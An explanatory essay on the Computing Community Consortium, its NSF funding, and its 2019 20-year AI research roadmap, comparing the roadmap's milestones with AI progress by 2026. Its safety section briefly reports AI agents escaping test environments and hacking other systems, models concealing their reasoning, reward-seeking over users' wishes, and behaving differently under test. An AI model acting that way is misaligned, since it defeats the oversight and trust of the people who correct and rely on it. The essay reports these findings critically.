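# The Computing Community Consortium and its 20-Year Roadmap for AI Research

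## How the Computing Community Consortium works and how it made the AI roadmap

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) is a committee of American computer scientists that proposes long-term directions for computing research. It belongs to the Computing Research Association (CRA), a non-profit whose members are North American computing departments, laboratories and professional societies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's academic computing research, pays for the CCC. In August 2019 the CCC and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, published a 20-year roadmap for AI research in the United States. The roadmap describes what AI researchers hoped to achieve by about 2040 and what they wanted the federal government to pay for.

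The CCC matters outside computer science because academic researchers use it to advise the US government on what research to fund. Its budget is small, and its influence depends on federal agencies taking its reports as the considered view of a whole field, so anyone judging the roadmap needs to know who wrote it and who had a chance to object.

### Origin, money and leadership

The idea for the consortium came from NSF, whose computing directorate called for proposals on 10 March 2006. The consortium would identify the large shared facilities the field needed (Computing Research Association [CRA], 2006). Andrew Bernat, CRA's executive director, and Dan Reed, its board chair, had a broader hope that computing would have big questions of its own to draw students, investment and public support. In *NSF Selects CRA to Create Computing Community Consortium*, Bernat and Reed (2006) gave the nature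 of life in biology and the structure of the universe in physics as examples of such questions.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) submitted its proposal with letters of support from 132 PhD-granting programs, 16 corporations, seven national laboratories and research centers, and five professional societies, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *About the CCC* page. The page dates the proposal to October 2006, which must be a mistake, because NSF had already announced the award on 18 September in a release preserved as CRA's *NSF Taps CRA to Form Computing Community Consortium* (2006). The agreement was for $6 million over three years, but Grantome, a database of federal grants, lists it at $6,110,050 with an end date of March 2013, more than six years after the announcement. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington became the first chair of the CCC's council in March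 2007, according to Nextgov's *Computing Community Consortium Council names first chairman* (2007).

The award is a cooperative agreement, under which the funding agency stays more involved in the work than it would with an ordinary grant. In a 2008 interview, Computing Research News' *The Computing Community Consortium*, Lazowska said the CCC consults the National Science Foundation (NSF) closely on everything it does. Several members of the committee that advises NSF's computing directorate, including its chair, Richard Karp, also sat on the CCC council. Under NSF's *General Programmatic Terms and Conditions for the Computing Community Consortium (CCC)*, an NSF official approved the appointment of the council's chair and members, CRA reported to the agency every quarter, and the council worked to keep its activities in line with NSF's programs.

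NSF still approves the chair. CRA named Bill Gropp to the post in October 2025, for a term to June 2028, but NSF could not approve the appointment until a government shutdown ended (Hazenbush, 2025, *Bill Gropp Named Chair of CRA's Computing Community Consortium (CCC)*). Gropp, a specialist in high-performance computing at the University of Illinois, followed Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University. Earlier chairs include Susan Graham, who handed over to Greg Hager in 2014; Mark Hill, who was chair when the roadmap came out; and Daniel Lopresti, who served from 2022 to 2024. A staff director runs the office. Erwin Gianchandani took the job in 2010, Ann Schwartz Drobnis followed in 2013, and Mary Lou Maher has held it since February 2024. The council has 22 members on staggered three-year terms, plus two officers.

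In 2022 NSF opened the CCC's role to competition. Its call, *Research Visioning for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* (National Science Foundation, 2022), offered a single organization between $1 million and $2 million a year to act as a "community proxy". CRA won again. In January 2024 the CCC announced an award of $5 million for two years (Griffin and Hazenbush, 2024, *CCC Receives $5 Million NSF Award to Continue Catalyzing the Research Community*). The federal record, as republished by HigherGov, shows the award starting at about $2.5 million, growing to $5.2 million by August 2025 and running to the end of 2027. In August 2026 NSF renewed its support for four more years, to 2030. *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning* (Mackoul, 2026) gives no amount. The annual range in the 2022 call would imply $4 million to $8 million, but that is only a guess, since the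 terms may have changed.

### From a proposal to a funding program

The Computing Community Consortium (2012) explained in an appeal for volunteers that a topic can reach the CCC in three ways: researchers propose it, a federal agency asks for it, or the CCC sees an opening and encourages people to pursue it.

Researchers with an idea write a proposal of at most six pages. According to Griffin (2024) in *CCC Accepting Visioning Proposals from the Community*, it should cover the state of the topic, the case for acting now, the organizers, a draft budget, the intended outcomes and a way to assess success. The proposers also suggest whom to invite, who must include people from industry, policy and funding organizations. Officials who may later fund a research program can therefore attend the meeting where researchers outline it. The CCC considers proposals as they arrive and tells organizers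 to allow at least nine months before the meeting.

The meeting is a visioning workshop, where invited experts spend several days working out a research agenda. The organizers write up the discussions, and for a large effort they put a draft out for comment. The CCC then publishes the report and takes it to the agencies. It has unusually easy access to NSF because its leaders hold a monthly call with the leaders of NSF's computing directorate.

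Bernat and Reed had a fairly detailed theory of how a report would become a funding program. A task force publishes a report on an idea's prospects and estimated cost. If the idea has wide support, the council asks the relevant agencies whether it deserves a closer look. If they agree, a small planning group works out the main lines of research, the likely sources of money and the scientists who should take part, then presents the plan to the agencies. A project that needs a large instrument goes to NSF's separate program for major facilities. This process depends mainly on agreement among researchers. Bernat and Reed expected agencies to set priorities according to how strongly the field supported each idea, and a settled consensus also helps an agency justify its budget.

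Robotics is the model case. The CCC paid for a series of workshops in 2008 and 2009, more than 100 experts wrote a roadmap, and researchers discussed it at length with officials. In June 2011 the government announced the National Robotics Initiative, a $70 million program across several agencies, which the CCC says was based on the roadmap. By the CCC's own count in 2012, more than half of its dozen or so visioning activities since 2007 had led to new federal calls for proposals.

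That rate would be impressive if the workshops caused the calls, but it is hard to know whether they did. Agencies suggest some of the topics, and an agency that asks for a workshop on a subject may already be planning to fund it. The CCC also takes some credit for a $200 million federal initiative on big data, announced in March 2012, because its members had written eight white papers on data analysis. The White House science office had requested those papers. Officials may well have found them useful, but we cannot tell from the sequence of events what they would have done without them.

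### Making the AI roadmap

The CCC started the AI roadmap by approaching AAAI's leadership in 2018. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University, its president-elect, became the roadmap's co-chairs. The CCC openly aimed to influence spending. When the draft came out, Wright (2019) wrote in *Request Comments on Draft* that the CCC wanted to inform federal priorities, including the AI investments that President Trump had recently prioritized by executive order.

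Gil and Selman designed three workshops, each with two academic leaders:

- Integrated intelligence, on combining separate AI abilities in one system (14–15 November 2018), under Marie desJardins and Ken Forbus.
- Meaningful interaction, on AI that works with people (8–9 January 2019), under Kathy McKeown and Dan Weld.
- Self-aware learning, on systems that learn reliably and can gauge their own uncertainty (17–18 January 2019), under Tom Dietterich and Fei-Fei Li.

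*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) reports that 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners took part in the workshops. They met as a full group and in breakout sessions, some on a social need such as cheaper health care and others on a technical problem. For each research area, they wrote "stretch goals", capabilities they hoped to see in 20 years, and then set milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years. The workshop leaders edited the reports and sent them back to the participants for comment.

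On 28 January 2019, ten days after the last workshop, the organizers presented a preliminary version of the roadmap at AAAI's annual conference in Honolulu. More than 500 people came to the town hall, which had about 50 minutes of presentation and 50 of questions. Drobnis, the CCC's director, called the response "extremely positive" in *AI Roadmap is Presented to the Community at the AAAI Conference* (2019). She singled out one comment, from Ed Feigenbaum, a veteran AI researcher at Stanford, who said the field needed "an army of AI stars, not just a platoon". Drobnis expected a draft in February and a final version in April, but the CCC posted an executive summary on 13 March and the full draft on 13 May, and released the final text on 6 August.

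The co-chairs were also preparing material for government before the full draft was public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center used a freedom-of-information request to obtain a set of slides by Gil and Selman from the files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. The slides are dated 2 May 2019, eleven days before the full draft was released, though the date does not show when the commission received them. The ideas in the slides are marked as interim, but they include giving each proposed national research center about $100 million a year for several decades.

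Everyone else had from 13 to 28 May to comment on 117 pages. It is harder to say what those comments did. Gil and Selman write that they took in "numerous suggestions" during the months around the March summary. Their account of the process then stops at the release of the May draft, in almost the same words in the May draft itself and in the final report, so a reader of the final version never learns how many comments came in that month or what people asked for. What remains is the texts. The executive summary changed a good deal between the March version and August:

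| Executive summary | March 2019 | May 2019 | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recommendations | National AI infrastructure; workforce training | The same, plus protection for existing AI grant programs | The same three |
| Laboratories | Government organizations | "Living laboratories" serving areas such as health and education | The same, now with staff numbers |
| Machine learning drawing people away from other AI research | One of four listed obstacles | Absent | Absent |
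| Ethics and the future of work | Policy and law, within a curriculum item | Policy and law, within an interdisciplinary item | Two items of their own |
| Keeping the US ahead in AI | Part of the closing argument | Part of the closing argument | Absent |

Some of the later edits are the kind that critical readers ask for. In May, Gil and Selman described AI's impact on American health care as "already profound", but by August they described it as "largely untapped in clinical settings", which is close to the opposite. They also added respect for privacy to the goals for human–AI interaction, along with the idea that users should be able to correct a system's behavior directly. The new items on ethics partly restored an earlier emphasis, since the organizers had listed AI policy and ethics among their recommendations at the January town hall. Comments may have prompted these changes, or the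 co-chairs may have changed their minds on their own. The published record does not show which.

### Invited experts and their own funding

The obvious worry about this procedure is that people who depend on federal grants used it to recommend more of them. In the May slides, for example, Gil and Selman compared AI with the Apollo program ($144 billion in 2019 dollars), the Hubble telescope and the Human Genome Project, and called AI investment "low-risk high-return". Their sales pitch may be correct, but it isn't a neutral estimate of what the money would buy.

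NSF's closeness to the CCC makes this worse. The agency funds the committee, approves its chair and talks to its leaders every month. It also has its own reasons to welcome the conclusion that its field needs more money. The CCC seems very unlikely to recommend a smaller budget for NSF's computing directorate.

The 91 participants were a small fraction of a society with more than 4,000 members, and universities outnumbered companies among the participating organizations by more than four to one. By Gil and Selman's own account, the large technology companies had the data, computers and engineers that universities lacked, so the people closest to the best-resourced work were thinly represented. The May draft listed Nina Mishra of Amazon on the steering committee. By August her name had been removed without explanation, and everyone left on the committee was a university researcher or CCC staff.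 Who takes part can shape the science as well as the budget. The complaint in March that excitement over machine learning was drawing faculty and students away from other areas of AI may have been sound, but researchers in those areas would be likely to feel that way anyway.

The CCC's best defense is openness. The town hall was large, the drafts were public, and more than 100 members of the research community contributed, according to *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (Wright, 2019). For some workshops the CCC also issues an open call for short papers and may invite the authors, as it did for a January 2019 meeting on thermodynamic computing, though Gil and Selman mention no such call in their account of the AI workshops. A more practical defense is that almost everyone able to write sensible 15-year milestones for machine learning either depends on research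 grants or works for a company with its own interests. The roadmap also could not award funding, since Congress sets the budget and NSF puts proposals through expert review.

These replies answer the charge of a closed circle better than the charge of self-interest. The CCC put the draft to the computing research community, and most people in that community would gain from the same recommendations. The largest change between March and May was a new demand that fresh initiatives must not come "at the expense of existing programs". There are decent arguments for this, since small grants train young researchers and keep unfashionable ideas alive, but it is also what current grant holders would want. No one had the job of arguing that the money would do more good in another science, or that industry would do some of the work anyway. An outside evaluator might have helped, but even the 2022 call,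 which required the winner to have a plan for evaluating its work, allowed a self-assessment.

So it seems reasonable to discount some parts of the roadmap more than others. The incentive most directly affects the size of the requests and the claim that only federal money would be enough. It also affects the research goals, because ambitious goals help sell a program, but the roadmap set dates for those goals, so anyone can compare them with what AI systems have since learned to do.

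## The roadmap's research goals compared with AI in 2026

Most of the roadmap is a research agenda in three parts, one for each workshop. Each part begins with short scenes from an imagined future, then describes the technical problems researchers would have to solve to make those scenes real.

### The three research areas

The roadmap made integrated intelligence a goal because AI programs were narrow. In 2019 a system could translate a sentence or play Go, but researchers had no general method for building one that did many such things. Gil and Selman wanted a "science of integration" for combining separate parts. One part was memory, modeled on human psychology, with a small working memory for the current task, a store of particular events, and a store of general knowledge. Another was metareasoning, in which a system uses a model of itself and data on its own performance to maintain itself.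 All of this would draw on open knowledge repositories, which are shared databases of facts in a form machines can use, such as a link between a country and its capital. Workshop participants estimated that everyday cultural knowledge would require around a billion facts.

In one scene, set in 2036, the head of a small business has an AI adviser that follows the news. Unrest breaks out in Riau, a part of Indonesia where the company has no suppliers. The adviser infers that the government will move security forces there and leave fewer to patrol the Strait of Malacca, so piracy may rise and shipments may arrive late. The managers arrange other suppliers and routes in time.

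The second area, meaningful interaction, addressed the limits of assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which answered short commands and needed engineers to build each subject, such as weather or music, separately. Workshop participants wanted systems that could hold a real conversation, combine speech with gestures, facial expressions and sensor data, and work in a team, which requires some model of what the other members believe and want. To give people reason to trust it, a system also had to explain itself and accept correction. In the workshop's example, a tenant named Susan comes home to a 24-hour eviction notice and asks her assistant for short-term housing. The assistant has a record that her lease runs for eight more months, so it asks what happened. It then finds the relevant law, explains the difficult passages and offers to put her in touch with legal aid and with people who have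 fought evictions. It doesn't reveal her situation to anyone else unless she agrees.

Machine learning systems find regularities in their training data and can fail badly when those regularities stop holding, for instance when a hospital uses a diagnostic program trained on a different group of patients. For self-aware learning, which does not involve consciousness, Gil and Selman proposed that each system should have a "competence model", a description of the conditions under which its answers are accurate. They also wanted systems to learn causes, not just which things occur together, because a causal model can predict what will happen if someone intervenes and what would have happened if they had acted differently. Finally, they wanted systems to be durable, able to detect changes in the world and adjust without engineers rebuilding them.

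The best illustration of this is a scene in which 10 million people evacuate before a hurricane. An AI system sets the traffic signals, using what it learned from normal traffic, and revises its plan as roads flood and cars crash. When the storm destroys sensors, the system estimates the missing readings from nearby ones. It passes control to other systems or to people when it detects that conditions are beyond what it can handle.

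### How to read the milestones

The agenda covers 37 topics, each with a stretch goal and three milestones. The last milestone is set at 15 years for most topics and at 20 years for five. Counted from publication in 2019, the 5-, 10- and 15-year milestones fall in about 2024, 2029 and 2034. Counting back from 2040 would move them a year later but would not change any result below.

The milestones' vague wording is a bigger difficulty, because few of the 111 include a number or a test. One for 2029, for example, is that AI systems will "combine a broad spectrum of components and learning mechanisms". Depending on how strictly someone reads this, AI systems could have met it in 2019 or might never meet it. The nine milestones in the table are more specific than most, so they don't represent the whole set.

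| Milestone | Due | Result by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an extended dialogue on one topic | 2024 | Met | Chatbots have done this since about 2022 |
| Change topic, return to earlier ones and keep track of what people intend | 2034 | Early | Chatbots do this routinely, and some store details from past conversations |
| Users' interaction with a system does 20 percent of its maintenance, then 80 percent | 2024 and 2029 | Not checkable | There is no agreed way to measure the share |
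| Read a textbook, work the exercises and prepare customized lessons | 2034 | Early | Models now solve problems far harder than textbook exercises |
| Discover and explain causal models that experts would consider publishable | 2039 | Not checkable yet | The best AI results are in mathematics, which is a different kind of discovery |
| Give understandable reasons for independent actions | 2024 | Met as worded | Models give reasons readily, but these may not be the true ones |
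| Accept correction from users | 2024 | Met in ordinary use | The milestone does not require the correction to last |
| Map all existing cognitive architectures onto one common model | 2024 | Missed, and bypassed | The leading AI systems do not use such architectures |

The workshop set its milestone for dialogue that moves among several topics ten years after its milestone for dialogue that stays on one, presumably because each seemed to need its own mechanism for tracking context. Chatbots acquired both abilities at nearly the same time. The workshop correctly predicted what people would want from a conversation, but it misjudged which parts would be hard to build.

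AI reached the textbook milestone well ahead of schedule. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. A system that can do this can work the exercises in most textbooks. The milestone requires only that the system prepare lessons, whether or not they teach students well.

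Progress toward the maintenance milestone is hard to measure, even though the milestone is stated in percentages. Gil and Selman observed that the best systems of 2019 needed hundreds or thousands of engineers to build, maintain and extend them, and the workshop hoped that users would take over most of that work simply by using the system. People now adapt chatbots by telling them their preferences, but the underlying model still changes mainly when its maker trains a new one. It isn't clear how many saved preferences would equal one round of training.

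Gil made more specific predictions about scientific discovery than the roadmap did. In a talk that he prepared and Selman delivered at a conference in Seattle, he suggested that AI systems would independently reproduce major findings from scientific articles by 2030, could serve as research assistants by 2035, and might be co-authors by 2040, pursuing hypotheses of their own (Douglas, *CCC @ AAAS 2020*, 2020). The last of these has arguably already happened in theoretical computer science. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

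AI has done less well on research that is harder to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A proof can be correct no matter where it came from, but a causal claim about a disease or an economy depends on data, experimental design and judgment about other explanations. The causal milestone could still be reached well before 2039, but success in mathematics is weak evidence that it already has been.

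The workshop wanted systems to explain their actions so that people would know when to trust them, but a system can meet the wording of the milestone on explanations without serving that purpose. Current models will clearly summarize why they did something, but the summary may leave out what actually drove the action. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning shows. The field may be moving away from the roadmap's goal on this point.

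### Large trained models instead of modules

The last row of the table shows the clearest failure, and the broader expectation behind it also failed. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, with fixed parts for memory, perception and decision-making. The integrated intelligence workshop expected such designs to guide AI, and hoped that by 2024 researchers would have mapped all of them onto one common model. Instead, the systems that met the dialogue and textbook milestones were very large neural networks. Companies trained them on enormous amounts of text, first to predict what came next and then to be useful. The networks learned much of their knowledge during training, without anyone entering a billion facts into a repository. They hold it in their numerical settings, where no one can look up a fact as they could in a database.

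The order of events also differed. The textbook milestone was the last of three steps. First, robots would learn manipulation and assembly in simulated worlds, because robotics seemed the field most likely to produce good internal representations. Researchers would then extend the method to conversation and social life, and finally a system would read a textbook. In practice, language models reached the third step without going through the robotics step.

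Gil and Selman discussed several ingredients of today's AI. They credited massive datasets and growing computing power with much of the recent progress, and they listed a single system without modules as one possible design, leaving open which design was best. They noted that a network trained on a large collection of images could be adapted to medical pictures by retraining only the last layer or two. They also recommended attention, a technique for picking out the relevant parts of an input, which is central to today's language models, though their main example of its use was traffic forecasting.

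The roadmap does not discuss language models, and none of its 111 milestones concerns what might happen if someone trained an existing kind of network at a much larger scale. There was already some reason to consider this. In February 2019, six months before the final version, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a network that had learned to predict the next word and could then attempt several language tasks without separate training for each. But GPT-2 was unreliable, and many capable researchers drew no large conclusion from it.

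The modular view can be reasonably defended, because the most useful AI agents of 2026 combine neural networks with other components. They search the web, run code, consult databases and store notes for later, and engineers have to decide how these parts fit together, which resembles the integration problem the workshop described. But these agents depend on one large model to interpret the request and choose what to do next, and the agenda contains no plan for building such a model. The workshop seems to have been right that capable systems would need broad knowledge, memory and tools, but mostly wrong about the source of their general ability.

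Large models still have trouble with several problems on the roadmap's list, such as reporting their uncertainty and giving faithful explanations of their outputs. To solve these, researchers may yet need the more structured methods that the roadmap preferred. But a funder who had followed the agenda closely in 2019 would have spread money over dozens of separate abilities, many of which soon emerged together in large models.

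### The forecast about general intelligence

In the introduction, while explaining the term AI, Gil and Selman wrote that no AI system of 2019 had general intelligence and that after another 20 years of research AI systems would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". They gave no argument for this prediction and did not define what would count as general intelligence.

The prediction also seems inconsistent with the roadmap's own goals. By 2040, according to the stretch goals, AI systems would show human-like thinking in complex social environments, negotiate with teammates, learn from natural language instruction, and perform competently on completely new tasks. A system that did all of this would be general by most ordinary standards. Perhaps no single system was expected to reach all the goals, or perhaps the goals were aspirations and the prediction was the real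 expectation. The second reading would imply less confidence in the research program than the roadmap's requests for money suggest.

With 13 years left, the forecast looks very likely to fail. The ARC tests are one useful measure because they use unfamiliar puzzles, which makes memorized answers less useful. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on the test of that name. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on it, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the newer ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The gap suggests that the software around the model still matters a good deal.

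Performance in real jobs is less even. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. Results like these support the view that general intelligence has not arrived, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will still be far from it in 2040, given how much changed between 2019 and 2026.

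Prominent forecasters now expect it much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gives a provisional 65 percent chance to what Legg calls "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both work for a company that gains from optimism about AI, so their dates deserve some of the same skepticism as the roadmap's funding requests. But even if it takes four times as long as they expect, the roadmap's forecast would probably be wrong too.

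Douglas reports that Selman told the Seattle session that by about 2030, $1,000 of computing resources would match the computing and storage capacity of the human brain. Computing power alone does not produce intelligence, but this forecast was a reason to expect faster progress, and someone who believed it might have allowed for more uncertainty about the following decade.

### Safety without loss of control

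The roadmap's forecast of slow progress probably shaped how it handled safety. If AI stays far from general intelligence until 2040, the main dangers are faulty products, biased decisions and misuse. Gil and Selman covered these dangers, often in sensible detail.

The 20-Year Roadmap defines AI safety in engineering terms, as reliable operation, prevention of damage, resilience to failure, predictability, monitoring and control. Its executive summary mentions "AI safety engineering" under workforce training, as an example of an interdisciplinary field that students should enter. Much of the technical work on safety is in the section on trustworthy learning, which lists four reasons to distrust a system. The system's data may be unrepresentative, its designers may have framed the problem wrongly, an attacker may have tampered with it, or it may be too complicated for anyone to understand.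 The proposed remedies include margins of safety like those in a bridge, continuous checks that the system's assumptions still hold, and simpler models that people can inspect.

The roadmap has a section on aligning AI with human values, but it treats alignment mostly as skill in ethical reasoning. By 2024 systems would take ethical requirements into account, by 2029 they would reason about conflicts between norms, and by 2034 they would reason broadly about the ethics of their own and others' actions, "perhaps more efficiently than humans". This leaves out the basic problem that a system, like a person, can reason very well about ethics and still act on some other goal. Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied a problem of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run and taught each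 that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded, a tendency that more ethical reasoning would not obviously fix.

The 2040 goal for alignment goes further and may be unsafe. AI systems would "act to prevent others, both human and AI systems, from engaging in unethical behavior". In the same chapter, workshop participants also wanted people to be able to intervene when an AI system makes a mistake. The two goals conflict whenever a system wrongly judges that the person correcting it is behaving unethically. Gil and Selman did not discuss which goal should take priority.

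The roadmap's section on manipulation comes closest to the problem of deceptive AI. It describes a health-coaching robot that wins a person's trust and then sells them expensive meal plans they don't need, and it raises the question, "Whose interests does the AI serve and how would one really know?" In this example, the robot serves a company's interests. The milestones call for AI systems that follow ethical guidelines when they try to persuade people, warn users about manipulation by humans or other machines, and eventually detect and control such manipulation. The roadmap contains no case in which an AI system deceives its own developers to protect a goal, resists correction or escapes human control.

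By late 2026 this had become a practical concern. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report on planned European investigations. These incidents show that a user's ability to correct a chatbot in conversation, which the table counts as met, is a much weaker safeguard than control over a capable agent that can act on other computers. They are not evidence that the agents wanted freedom or anything else.

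The workshops cannot fairly be blamed for failing to predict particular incidents, but they could have known about the general worry. Stuart Russell had argued for years that a capable machine with a badly chosen objective might resist being switched off. Gil and Selman named him among their advisers and thanked the center he founded, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, for its contributions. The acknowledgments don't describe what Russell or the center suggested, and they include a notice that contributors may not share the opinions in the text, so the center's inclusion is not evidence that its researchers found the treatment of safety adequate.

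There is little published criticism of the roadmap on this point. The organizers listed concern about safety and transparency as background in their slides for the January 2019 town hall, AAAI's *A 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (2019), and presented it as a question about how to set policy. The closest thing to a public exchange came in Seattle a year later, when someone asked how to prevent the misuse of AI. According to Douglas, Selman replied that AI is inherently open to both good and bad uses, and that society must work to align it with human values, for instance through government grants that address ethics and long-term impacts. That answer does not cover risks from a system that no one is misusing. The CCC returned to the engineering side of safety in a 2020 report on assured autonomy.

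Ordinary reliability work also helps to some extent with the more extreme risks, which is the best argument for the roadmap's approach. Monitoring, accurate uncertainty estimates and usable explanations would all make a deceptive system easier to catch. But the methods in the trustworthy learning section mostly assume that the system is not working against the people who test it, and that attacks come from outside. A model that can recognize a test and change its behavior breaks that assumption, and the roadmap offered no milestone for detecting such a model.

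## What the roadmap asked of government and what was done

Gil and Selman did not think American universities could carry out this agenda with the resources they had in 2019. They reported that many AI professors were moving to technology companies for their data and computers. The companies kept much of this closed to everyone else. Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about the world, held about a billion entities and 70 billion statements about them. Outside researchers could neither study it properly nor afford to build another.

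The roadmap argued for public money because companies mostly pursue near-term products, leaving long-term questions to universities. Speech recognition, for example, took about four decades of mostly academic research before it was ready to sell. The roadmap also predicted that industry would produce only limited innovations until someone answered the basic questions. That prediction has held up poorly, because companies developed the large language models of the 2020s mostly with their own money, though they built on decades of publicly funded work on neural networks. The gap in resources was real, and in 2026 NSF still described researchers' access to AI infrastructure as "highly uneven".

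Gil and Selman asked the federal government for a national AI infrastructure, training at every level of the AI workforce, and more money for existing research grants.

### Research centers and the NSF AI Institutes

The proposed infrastructure had four parts. Researchers would share open platforms of data, software and computing power, and compete in long-running challenges whose rules they set themselves. Each national research center would bring many universities together to work on one theme, such as trustworthy AI. Mission-driven laboratories would be working hospitals, schools or homes, equipped so that researchers could collect data and test systems where people would use them.

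Gil and Selman priced the centers and laboratories but not the platforms or challenges. They also didn't say how many centers or laboratories the country needed, so the request has no total cost. The nearest thing the government has funded is a network of NSF AI Institutes, research groups spread over several universities.

| | Research center (requested) | Mission-driven laboratory (requested) | NSF AI Institute (funded) |
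|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | About $100 million | About $100 million, plus operating costs | About $4 million |
| Duration | At least 10 years | Several decades | Usually 5 years, with a chance of renewal |
| People | 100 faculty, 50 visiting fellows, 200 engineers, 500 students | 50 permanent researchers, 50 visitors, 100–200 engineers and technicians, 100 domain experts and staff | Varies |

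NSF and the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs opened the first competition for institutes on 8 October 2019, two months after the final roadmap came out. The call for proposals, NSF (2019), offered to fund one to six institutes and about eight planning grants. NSF and the Agriculture Department funded seven institutes in 2020, for more than $140 million, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *U of I to lead two of seven new national artificial intelligence*. Eleven more followed in 2021, and NSF announced another seven in 2023.

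On 29 July 2025 NSF announced $100 million, with Capital One and Intel as partners, for five institutes and a central hub. Three of the five were renewals of institutes from the 2020 group. The hub, NSF AIVO, then counted 29 institutes in the network.

The 2026 awards were also renewals. NSF increased funding for an MIT-led physics institute from $4 million to $4.98 million a year for five more years (MIT News, *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*). An institute for optimization, the mathematics of finding the best plan or schedule, received $20 million through 2031 (Tang, 2026, *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute*). An institute for adult learning received $18.4 million over the same period (Johnson, 2026, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*).

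NSF does not renew its AI institutes automatically. *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), published by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that NSF declined in 2025 to renew an Oklahoma-led institute for weather and climate, and that no competition for new institutes was open in September 2026. An institute that wins renewal will have ten years of funding in total, as the roadmap wanted for its centers, but its researchers could not count on the second five years when they started.

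The difference in scale is much larger. A center would have 800 faculty, engineers and students. At an assumed $150,000 each, which is probably too high for students and too low for experienced engineers, they would cost $120 million a year, fairly close to the roadmap's figure of $100 million. An institute with $20 million over five years gets $4 million a year, which Oregon State University's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) gives as the annual limit in the first competition. One center would therefore cost as much as 25 to 30 institutes, or about as much as all 29 if they ran at once on $4 million a year each.

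The CCC noticed this at the time. Wright (2019), in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*, called the institutes "considerably less ambitious" than the proposed centers but thought they could be a "down-payment". Seven years later, larger funding has not followed. The optimization institute's renewal is for the same $20 million that NSF offered in 2019, although prices have since risen by about a quarter. The MIT institute's increase roughly matches inflation.

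The smaller program was not obviously a mistake. Gil and Selman suggested cognitive architectures as one possible theme for a center. If NSF had opened such a center in 2020, it would have spent more than half a billion dollars by now on an approach that the leading AI systems do not use. The center might have changed direction, but its theme and ten-year commitment would have made that harder. Spreading the money over 29 institutes limits the damage from any one bad choice.

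No institute could train a leading language model on $4 million a year, so the institutes mostly work on methods and applications. The adult learning institute, for instance, has reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses, by Johnson's count. That is a respectable number of users for the money, but it doesn't measure how much they learned.

### Shared computing, data and laboratories

Gil and Selman wanted the open platforms to provide data repositories, software, storage and cloud computing that any academic researcher could use. The CCC was making an early case for something like the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program to give researchers shared computing, data and models.

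Congress took the first step toward the NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The Act set up a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI, gave the AI institutes a basis in law, and directed NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to plan the NAIRR. It also authorized about $4.8 billion for AI research at NSF over five years, though Congress has to provide the money separately each year.

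The task force started work in June 2021, and in January 2023 it recommended spending $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years. NSF opened a pilot a year later, using computing time, data and models that other agencies and companies contributed. In October 2026 NSF still described the program as a pilot on its main AI page, *Super Intelligence*. NSF has also planned an operations center for the NAIRR, with a single award of up to $35 million over five years, according to Granted. An operations center coordinates a resource and does not pay for most of its computers, so the $35 million is not directly comparable to the $2.6 billion. Still, after nearly three years as a pilot, the program is probably well short of what the task force had in mind.

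In July 2026 NSF also announced $83 million for shared research data systems. That summer it started a $100 million program for up to ten state and regional computing hubs, which it encourages to connect with the NAIRR. Universities, states, companies and philanthropies are to pool resources for the hubs' computing, while NSF pays for coordination, specialist staff and training. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the arrangement by saying no federal program could achieve the same scale alone. Gil and Selman had also expected some money from industry and foundations, but they thought the whole effort would need large and sustained federal investment.

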